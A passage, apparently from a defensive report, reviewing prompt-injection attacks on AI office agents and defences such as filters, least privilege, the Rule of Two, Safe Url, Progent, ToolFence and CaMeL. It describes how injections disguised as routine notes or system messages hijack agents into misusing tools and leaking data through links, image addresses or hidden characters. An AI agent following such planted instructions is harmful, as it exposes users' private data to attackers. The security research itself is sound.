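The other ten defend against prompt injection, and the researchers tested eight of them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives results for seven of these eight on two models. "Static" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and "search" is the share of scenarios in which the search attack succeeded within 800 queries. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed with the defence in place.

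| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
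| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (second run with a different task) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The increase from the static column to the search column makes the defences look worse than they are, because the search attack had hundreds of tries at each scenario. Even with no defence, the rate on Gemini rose from 30% to 100%. Comparing a defence's search result with the search result for no defence gives a better measure of what the defence contributes.

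On that comparison, spotlighting and sandwiching did almost nothing for Gemini. PIGuard did better, but it blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed only about half as many tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 Mini results, where spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, although results varied a lot between runs and some of the drop may be chance. The static test was useless for GPT-5 Mini because it gave a 0% attack success rate in every row, while the search attack succeeded in between 47% and 81% of scenarios.

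The eighth defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains the model to resist prompt injection. Against Llama 3.3 70B without this training, the search attack succeeded in every scenario, with a median of 14 queries. Against the trained version, it succeeded in 96% of scenarios, with a median of 37 queries.

StruQ failed in every case tested, mostly to injections that imitated a system message. Data Sentinel checks whether untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret key. An attacker got past it by switching the model from one classification task to another, and the model performed the new task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

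Many of the injections that got past the filters read like routine office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires an extra step. Adding more filters didn't help, because the attacks got past both the model and the filters.

More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Every challenge was beaten by at least one person. People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios, and people collectively succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the program had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

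Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences. They mostly used the same tests as each defence's designers, so the goals and benchmarks differ. For instance, the 100% attack success rate against StruQ is for making a small model print a chosen phrase, while the 71% rate against PIGuard is for making an agent misuse its tools.

Adaptive attacks don't always succeed this often. Narisetty and colleagues cite other optimised attacks that succeeded against SecAlign 88% of the time on one benchmark but 46% on another. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios.

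Their results also mostly concern models trained on attacks prepared in advance. In image recognition, the training that produced real robustness generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and it worked only for the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's GPT-Red does something similar for prompt injection, so newer models may be harder to break than the ones in the table.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

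If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive attacker's success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. They say these figures come from coding environments. That may be a mistake, because Anthropic's document for the later Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, gives results at one, ten and 100 attempts for a more general benchmark, and at one and 200 for coding. Whichever benchmark was used, the success rate rose with repeated attempts.

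| Attempts | Same 4.7% chance everywhere | Observed | 7.5% chance in 63% of scenarios, none in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The formula predicts near-certain success after a hundred attempts, but the observed figure is far lower. The most likely reason is that some scenarios stay hard however often the attacker tries, as in CAISI's tests. The last column assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the others, and this simple assumption almost matches the real data.

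That does not mean 37% of the scenarios were safe. Many other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit the three data points, and a hundred attempts can't distinguish an impossible attack from one that works once in 10,000 tries. Attempts also aren't independent. The total will be lower if an attacker keeps sending slight variations of an email that all fail for the same reason, and higher if the attacker learns from failures.

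Narisetty and colleagues describe this as a defence whose chance of failure "climbs toward certainty", but the numbers don't support a claim that strong. In the public contest that CAISI helped to analyse, which had 464 participants and 41 scenarios, Gray Swan found that people kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate for three weeks, which suggests that attackers don't run out of ideas. That constant rate is compatible with the earlier numbers, because successful attacks can keep coming from the same weak scenarios while others resist attack.

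The contest also shows how much a single-attempt success rate depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust of the 13 models, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, compared with the 4.7% above. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user, and many were presumably unskilled attackers.

### Results for the models of 2026

Developers vary widely in what they publish about resistance to adaptive attackers. VentureBeat found that by the middle of 2026, only Anthropic among four large developers had shown how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta reported results on the AgentDojo benchmark.

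Most of the detailed results are therefore about Claude, and most come from its developer, Anthropic. The figures below for Opus 4.6 are from another VentureBeat report, those for Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In the graphical-interface tests, the agent operates a computer through its screen, as a person would.

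| Model and setting | Attempts or scenarios | Injection safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | Off | 3.7% |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | On | 0% |
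| Fable 5.1, three settings combined | 1 attempt | Off | 0.1% |
| Fable 5.1, three settings combined | 10 attempts | Off | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1, three settings combined | 15 attempts | Off | 1.0% |

The same model can be very robust in one setting and easy to hijack in another. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding test, but attackers usually succeeded in the graphical interface test, even with safeguards. Fable 5.1 was also weakest in graphical interfaces, but the gap was smaller. After 15 attempts, attacks had succeeded in 4.1% of cases in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the setting closest to the office assistant.

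The Opus 5 safeguards are two filters, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to beat both. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of what attackers would try, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. And if the attacks were not adapted to both filters, the result doesn't show how well the filters would hold against an attacker who does adapt.

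The Fable 5.1 figures come from a demanding but static test. Gray Swan took 1,804 human-written attacks from its contests, chosen because they worked on several models, and ran them in 37 scenarios. Anthropic switched off its injection defences but left on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking. These classifiers sent 23% of the runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, which resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5.1.

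Fable 5.1 did much better than models from other companies on this test. The best of those, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2% of cases after 15 attempts, and most failed in 24% to 53%. The other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards.

But the 1.0% measures Fable 5.1's resistance to attacks that were not written for it. Anthropic notes that models do worse when they were targets in the contests, because the attacks are often tailored to them. It leaves those models out of the comparison for that reason, which is fair to them.

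The score also depends on which attacks Gray Swan has collected so far. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the test. After Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, that rate rose to 4.8%, and Fable 5's rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic changed the testing conditions at the same time, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

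Outside companies have reported higher rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* inserts attacks modelled on real ones into long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between two and four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. PromptArmor's notes to the results include an undefined "k=5", which could mean that the attacker had five attempts at each case or that each figure is an average over five runs. The notes also don't mention safeguards.

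GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 33.3% on the same test, whereas OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 resisted more than 97% of attacks on several of its own benchmarks. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, a study for the company Alice, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight models as office agents, and every leading model failed in most of the 147 scenarios. PromptArmor and Alice both sell AI security, so they benefit from alarming results, while developers benefit from reassuring ones. Still, a model that resists nearly all the attacks its developer collected but a third fewer of someone else's has probably not learned to recognise injections in general.

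### What a low rate is worth

A lower attack success rate helps against attackers who don't try very hard. If the company's assistants read a million documents, 100 of them malicious, it should expect 30 hijackings when 30% of attacks work, but only one for every ten million documents when 0.1% work. Nasr and colleagues are among the most pessimistic about filters, but they still recommend them for stopping crude attacks.

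Trained models and filters help much less against an attacker who can practise. Anyone can open an account with the same assistant, test emails containing injections on it, and email the victim only once one works. The victim's company would see none of the failed attempts. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries needed to find a working injection ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. The company's protection against this attacker depends on how hard it is to find a working email, and an attack success rate measured on somebody else's emails is a poor estimate of that difficulty.

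An attack can also succeed or fail together across victims who use the same model and filter. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each inbox had an independent 0.1% chance of a leak, there would be one leak on average. With a shared model and filter, the email is more likely to fail almost everywhere or work in a large share of the inboxes. The average may be the same, but preparing for one leak would leave a company unprepared for several hundred.

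The acceptable rate of successful attacks depends on how much damage a hijacked agent can do. On average, a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million costs as much as a 10% chance of losing $10,000. Designers can try to reduce either the chance of a hijacking or the size of the loss, but they have more control over the loss because it depends mostly on what access they give the agent. The chance of a hijacking depends on how inventive attackers are, and they may later find better attacks.

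## Which access restrictions limit what a hijacked agent can do?

Designers who restrict an agent's access assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Suppose the planted email has made the office assistant try to send the user's contacts to a stranger. Whether it succeeds depends on which tools it has, what data it can reach and where it can send things. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. An assistant that can send mail freely could leak the whole mailbox, while one that can only save drafts could produce only a bad draft.

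### Least privilege for tools, data and credentials

Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail, for example, gets the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it. Permission to use a whole service is usually too broad, because one connection may let the agent search records, change them and administer the service. OpenAI advises companies to treat these as separate permissions and to review them after updates, which may give a read-only connector the ability to write.

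An agent needs access only to the data its task requires. To summarise unread email, it needs the unread messages, not ten years of archived mail. Checking outgoing mail doesn't make up for letting the agent read too much, because once a password-reset email is in the model's context, it can leak through any channel the check doesn't cover.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let software into an account. An assistant that logs in with the user's password can do everything the user can. OpenAI's guide recommends short-lived credentials that each work for one task and one resource. It also recommends that a separate service keep them outside the model's context. A hijacked model can't reveal a key that isn't in its context, but it can misuse the tools the key unlocks until the key expires.

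Even a narrow permission can allow actions nobody intended. In one of the guide's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but its job was to pay approved invoices, and a renewal commits the company to a new contract.

The permissions an agent needs also change from one task to the next, and sometimes partway through a task. One approach is to grant each permission only when a task needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as promising but still in need of research. This works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, which are a large part of why people want agents.

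### Sandboxes, network limits and logged-out browsing

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container with its own files, that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. It matters most for agents that run commands or open attachments. It doesn't restrict tools that reach outside it, so even in a perfect sandbox, a hijacked assistant with an email tool can still send out the user's contacts.

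Limits on outgoing network traffic let the agent's environment connect only to approved destinations, but designers can easily miss some of the ways data can leave. Opening a link or loading an image sends the web address to the site's server, and an attacker can have the agent put stolen data in that address. Willison (2024) described a less obvious case, in which chat systems such as Slack fetch a preview of any link that someone posts. A hijacked chatbot would only have to post a link containing the data, and the chat system would send it to the attacker's server even if the chatbot's own traffic were blocked.

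OpenAI says that the agent in its Atlas browser works with the same context and data as the user, which may include accounts the user has already logged into. Some developers offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. A malicious page can still mislead the agent in this mode, but the agent can't open the user's bank account. It also can't do any task that needs an account, which rules out nearly all of the office assistant's work.

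### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions and the outside communication sends the private data out. Email alone can supply all three, since a mailbox holds private messages, accepts text from anyone and can send mail to anyone. Willison also warns that users can create the combination by connecting tools from different makers, and that no single vendor can then protect them.

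Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working unsupervised should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is wider than Willison's version, because it covers actions such as deleting a file, even if no data leaves. An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check. Meta's own example is an email assistant much like the one here, and its options would affect the office assistant as follows:

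| Restriction | What the user loses | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Without A: the assistant reads mail only from approved senders | Summaries of mail from new customers and other strangers | Write from an approved sender's hijacked account |
| Without B: the assistant has no access to the real mailbox, calendar or contacts | Almost everything an office assistant is for | Make it send spam |
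| Limited C: it mails only approved recipients, or the user approves each draft | Automatic replies to everyone else | Put false statements in a summary, or rely on a careless approval |

Limiting C is probably the best choice for most offices, because the assistant can still read everything, and replying to strangers is a small part of its work. Approving senders can still let planted text through, because a trusted colleague may forward an outsider's email from an approved address.

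An agent can also change its properties during a session if it does so in a safe order. The office assistant could research a customer on the web, lose its ability to browse or send mail, and then open the mailbox to write a briefing. It must not regain those abilities later in the session, because the web pages remain in the model's context and may contain instructions to steal data. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that designs that satisfy it can still fail.

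### Source-sink analysis and OpenAI's Safe Url

The Rule of Two applies to a whole agent, but designers also need to know where to put each check. OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The designer traces the routes from sources to sinks and puts a safeguard on each route. The office assistant's sources are all the untrusted content it reads. Its most obvious sink is the email-sending tool, but a link or image in the summary is also a sink if the user's mail program loads it automatically.

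Safe Url is OpenAI's safeguard for web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted websites, though simpler, can be bypassed because many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so an attacker can route a request through a trusted site to a hostile one. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

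Safe Url instead checks the exact address. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of addresses on the public web. Before the agent loads a page or image, software looks for its address in the index. If the address is there, the agent loads it, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. If an attacker's instructions had just made the agent build an address from Anna's phone number, that address would not be in the index. The software would then either tell the agent to try something else or warn the user.

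Some harmless links also trigger the warning. OpenAI's example is a car search link that reveals the user lives in London. Every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it needs confirmation.

*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. An agent can still reveal a little through which public pages it opens, and small leaks can add up. The blog's author, who reported the original flaw to OpenAI in 2023, also found that an early version of the safeguard was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. The check only works if each new feature uses it. Because Safe Url covers only web addresses, the office assistant's email tool would need a separate safeguard.

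### A policy for every tool call

A policy is an explicit rule, checked by ordinary software outside the model, that says which tool calls the agent may make. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put this check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, which are the values the model gives the tool. The software applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A policy for the office assistant, in a simplified version of their format, might be:

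```
forbid send_email
    when attachment = "/shared/salaries.pdf"

allow send_email
    when number of recipients = 1
    and recipient matches ^[a-z.]+@company\.example$
    and (attachment is empty
         or attachment matches ^/shared/[a-z0-9-]+\.pdf$)

otherwise: block the call and tell the agent why
```

The symbols ^ and $ mark the beginning and end of the text, so the whole address has to fit the pattern.

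Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Anna the quarterly figures. The model proposes a call with the recipient anna@company.example and the attachment /shared/q3-figures.pdf. The forbidding rule covers a different file, so it doesn't apply. The call meets every condition of the allowing rule because it has one recipient, the address fits the company's pattern, and the attachment is a PDF in the shared folder. The software therefore runs the email tool.

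Later the model follows the instructions in the planted email and proposes a call to email files@outside.example, with the contact list in the body and no attachment. The forbidding rule again doesn't apply. The number of recipients and the empty attachment are acceptable, but the address doesn't match the pattern. No rule allows the call, so the software blocks it and returns an error message. The assistant can then go back to writing the summary.

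Small mistakes in a policy can undo this. Without the $ after the company's domain, an address ending in @company.example.outside.example could pass. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It also points out that checking tool calls doesn't stop attacks on the agent's written answers, such as a false statement in the summary.

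Calls that are harmless separately may be harmful together. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system aimed mainly at malicious tools. It gives the example of network access, which is reasonable for a weather query but unsafe after the agent has read private data. The system's rules therefore cover combinations of calls. The full set of rules classified all 20 of the paper's test scenarios correctly, and accuracy fell substantially without the rules about combinations. A similar rule could stop the office assistant from emailing outsiders once it has opened the contact list.

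### When the tool is allowed but the argument is the attacker's

The policy above still lets a hijacked assistant send the contact list to anyone in the company, including a colleague whose account the attacker controls, because the recipient matches the allowed pattern and no rule checks the message body.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes an example of within-tool hijacking in which the user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. An injected message elsewhere gives a different account number. The attacker's payment differs only in the recipient, so a rule that restricts the tool or the amount would still allow it.

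ToolFence ties sensitive arguments to their source. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, but no untrusted content, and writes a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and sets one of three rules for each argument: the value must match one in the user's request or a trusted record, it must come from a specified field in a specified tool's output, or the agent may choose it freely.

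Ordinary software then checks every call. The payment goes through only if the recipient's account number came from the bill the user named, so a number from another message fails. The permission covers one payment, so the agent can't pay again. For the office assistant, "send Anna the figures" could allow sending only to the address that the contacts tool returned for Anna, which would rule out the hijacked colleague's account. Systems that label all data with its origin extend this kind of check.

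If the agent needs a step that the original permissions left out, another isolated model reviews the proposal and may grant a new permission. Tests suggest that the bindings provide much of the security and the reviews much of the usefulness. On ASB, a benchmark that includes attacks on an agent's memory, Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
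|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| ToolFence without bindings | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| ToolFence without reviews | 4.8% | 35.8% |

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the average attack success rate from 21.2% to zero across six standard ways of writing injections, none of which was designed to beat ToolFence. The share of user tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Runs took 1.63 times as long.

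It did much worse on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records in a long task. The success rate there fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues found that such attacks can make a malicious step look necessary to the task, so the reviewing model grants too broad a permission.

Knowing where a value came from also doesn't show that it is genuine. In a separate test, ToolFence's most detailed checks let through only five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. A forged bill would cause the same problem, because the account number would come from the document the user had named.

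*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a similar limit, under which untrusted content may supply the details of an authorised task but not widen it. If the user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's location but may not add another recipient. SARA, the system built on this principle, kept the attack success rate to at most 0.63% in four main tests. But SARA depends on judgements about meaning, which can be wrong, so it offers less certainty than a fixed rule about recipients.

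### Who writes the policies?

People can write the rules that hold for every task, such as a ban on mailing the contact list, but they can't write a separate policy for each request a user might make. Two alternatives are to learn those policies from past behaviour or to have a model write them.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns access restrictions from an agent's harmless runs during a trial period. It groups similar inputs and turns them into patterns, and also learns the usual order of tool calls, hours of use and input lengths. After 60 training runs for each of two applications, it caught 18 of 20 policy violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless runs.

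The quality of the rules depends heavily on the examples. With only ten runs, one learned pattern accepted any text. Abaev and colleagues describe their printed example policy as restricting a research agent to text files in two folders, but its pattern also accepts any other text file whose path contains no spaces.

The method depends on a trial period free of attacks. If a planted email worked during that period, the software could learn to accept the attacker's address as a normal recipient. It also treats anything new as suspicious, so the office assistant might be unable to write to a new customer.

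Progent has a language model write the policy. The model bases the first version of the policy only on the user's request and the list of tools, which the attacker can't influence. But the agent may need permissions that can't be worked out from the request. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, no one knows that they include posting a summary on Slack until the agent reads the email. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with web pages, where working out which permissions a task needs means interpreting a page that the attacker may have partly written.

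Progent allows the model to propose changes as it learns more, but checks each change with a solver, a program that can settle such logical comparisons exactly. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the proposed policy allows. The software applies the change automatically if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval, from a person or from settings chosen beforehand, if the new policy allows anything that the old one did not. Adding permission to send email needs approval, for example, while restricting Slack messages to the user's own account does not. An injection may cause the model to propose a dangerous change, but it can't disguise the change as a harmless one.

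In Shi and colleagues' own test on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, without later changes, cut it to 2.5%. They set the system to approve every request for more access, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% rate therefore depended on GPT-4o writing sensible policies when faced with AgentDojo's standard attacks, not on anyone refusing a dangerous change.

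### How much the independent test of Progent shows

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which again served as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the policy-writing model would permit it. The figures are the average shares of security cases in which the attack succeeded:

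| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop with the standard attack is encouraging, but the last column gives little evidence of how Progent would hold up against a determined attacker. The attack meant to be stronger did worse overall. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, in which case the poorer result would not be due to Progent. They also wrote the template by hand, without the repeated scoring and rewriting that Nasr and colleagues used to break other defences.

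The results for Workspace, the environment closest to the office assistant, can't be used to judge Progent because no attack succeeded there even without it. A more capable agent might have carried out attacks that Qwen couldn't, and a more capable policy writer might have resisted more attacks. Nobody tested an attack that used only tools Progent had already allowed, the kind ToolFence was built to stop. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations, and their company builds security tools on the same general design.

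In this setting, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a way to test a policy that doesn't depend on how easily a particular model falls for an injection. The test software inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker had taken complete control, so any protection has to come from the policy. This is a better test of whether the policy blocks a particular call, but the attacker follows a script and doesn't try to reach its goal through other calls that the policy allows.

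### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

Meta's rule, Safe Url and Progent can all hand difficult cases to a person, but this works only if the person reads the request. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless, but a stream of harmless requests dulls attention just as a filter's false alarms do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

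Asking users for approval less often helps. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval. The wording matters too. OpenAI advises showing the effect of an action, what it affects and where any data will go, not just the name of a familiar tool. Users have a much better chance of spotting an attack if the request says "Send 214 contacts to an address you have never written to" rather than "Allow the assistant to send email?"

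Even a clear approval request may not help if the attacker has also deceived the user. The planted email might claim that a new auditor needs the contact list by noon, and a user who has read it may approve the transfer for the same reason the model proposed it.

Some developers are moving away from frequent permission prompts. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode the default for its coding agent on several plans. Anthropic describes this mode as a safer way to skip permission requests. For the office assistant, a sensible compromise would be to ask the user about mail to new outside addresses and to block exports of the full contact list outright. A user who needs to export the list can do it by hand.

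## Can an agent be built so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

A policy on tool calls limits what a hijacked assistant can do, but the model still chooses its next step after reading the planted email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, designers must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's written output can also cause harm, because a summary can contain a link that leaks data or text that misleads another agent later.

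Like access restrictions, this principle doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. However, it limits the agent to the kinds of task its design allows.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such an agent:

| Pattern | How it works | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Any injection in the results | The agent can't work with anything it finds |
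| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads untrusted content | Calls that the plan doesn't contain | The values in planned calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the others | One document's influence on how the agent treats the rest | A wrong answer about the malicious document itself |
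| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, while another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | Instructions that would reach the planner | False or manipulated text from the model that does the reading |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program, which can call tools and tool-less models | Calls that the program doesn't contain | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | An injection in the request that targets the final answer | An injection that changes the action itself |

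The action selector is very safe but not very useful. An office assistant built this way could open the calendar on request, but it couldn't summarise an email because it would never receive the email's text.

Map-reduce suits jobs that process many documents in the same way. If the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model reads each file and can answer only yes or no. The agent then sends the files marked yes. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into answering yes, but they could also get a file sent by submitting a real invoice.

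Context minimisation defends against injections in the user's own request. Someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and software deletes the request before the model writes the quote. For the office assistant, this defence matters mainly when the user has pasted text from elsewhere.

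### Sending today's schedule to the boss

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". An outsider has already sent a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction to email the schedule to a different address.

With plan-then-execute, the model writes its plan before it opens the calendar:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
send_email(to = "john.doe@company.com", body = ____)
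```

The software fetches the schedule, and the model reads it, including the planted entry, to fill in the email's body. The plan has already fixed the recipient and allows no extra calls, so the instruction to use a different address has no effect. But the attacker's text can influence everything in the body. The email might leave out a meeting or ask the boss to approve a payment, and it would come from the user's own account.

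The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, handles the same request in four steps:

1. The privileged model, which can call tools but never reads untrusted text, asks for today's calendar.
2. Ordinary software called the orchestrator fetches the calendar, stores it under the name $SCHEDULE, and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model has the quarantined model, which has no tools, turn $SCHEDULE into a readable list. The orchestrator stores the result as $LIST.
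4. The privileged model calls the email tool with John Doe's address and $LIST as the body. The orchestrator swaps in the real text as it sends the email.

The planted entry reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. The recipient again comes from the user's request, but the attacker can again change the body, because the quarantined model may follow instructions in the entry. Less private data is at risk, however, because the quarantined model receives only today's calendar and so can't add anything from the mailbox.

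Both designs protect the agent's control flow but not its data flow. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define control-flow integrity as a guarantee that the planner alone decides which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security would also stop untrusted data from manipulating the values that are passed to those calls or that determine whether those conditions are met.

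An attack on data flow can do as much damage as a new tool call. If the user says "reply to this email with the information the sender wants, based on my recent emails", the assistant's plan is to read the email, search the mailbox and send a reply. If the sender is an attacker, they can choose the search terms through the email and receive the results in the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden text in such an email could make the assistant look up extra information and conceal it in the reply using invisible characters.

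### When to take the tools away

A plan constrains an agent only if software enforces it. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to work out what that software must do. In this analysis, the model may respond to an injection by adding a call that isn't in the plan, and software called a monitor allows or denies each call.

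The safe rule is to permanently revoke every tool an injection could call, and to do so before the agent first reads untrusted text. Suppose the office assistant reads the planted email, then a confidential file, and then loses its email tool. An injected call can send the file before the tool is revoked. Revoking the tool between the email and the file is still too late, because the assistant may hold private data from an earlier session. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, so it doesn't cover attacks that make a sequence of calls.

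Dongol counts a disclosure as a leak only if the same plan, run with a model that never obeys untrusted text, would not have revealed the information. If the user has told the assistant to send the calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker who gets the calendar through an injection has not caused a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed it too. If the injection also extracts a password-reset code, that counts as a leak because the plan would not otherwise have revealed the code.

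Many tasks require the assistant to send email after it has read untrusted text, so a user may want to approve each email. The approval has to cover the exact message. If it only permits "the next email", an injected call can use that approval to send private data, and the assistant then can't send the reply the user meant to approve.

### CaMeL: a program written before any data is read

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns and adds protection for data flow. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and specifies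 the type of answer required.

If the user asks the office assistant to send Anna the quarterly figures, and says her new address is in one of today's emails, a simplified program might be:

```
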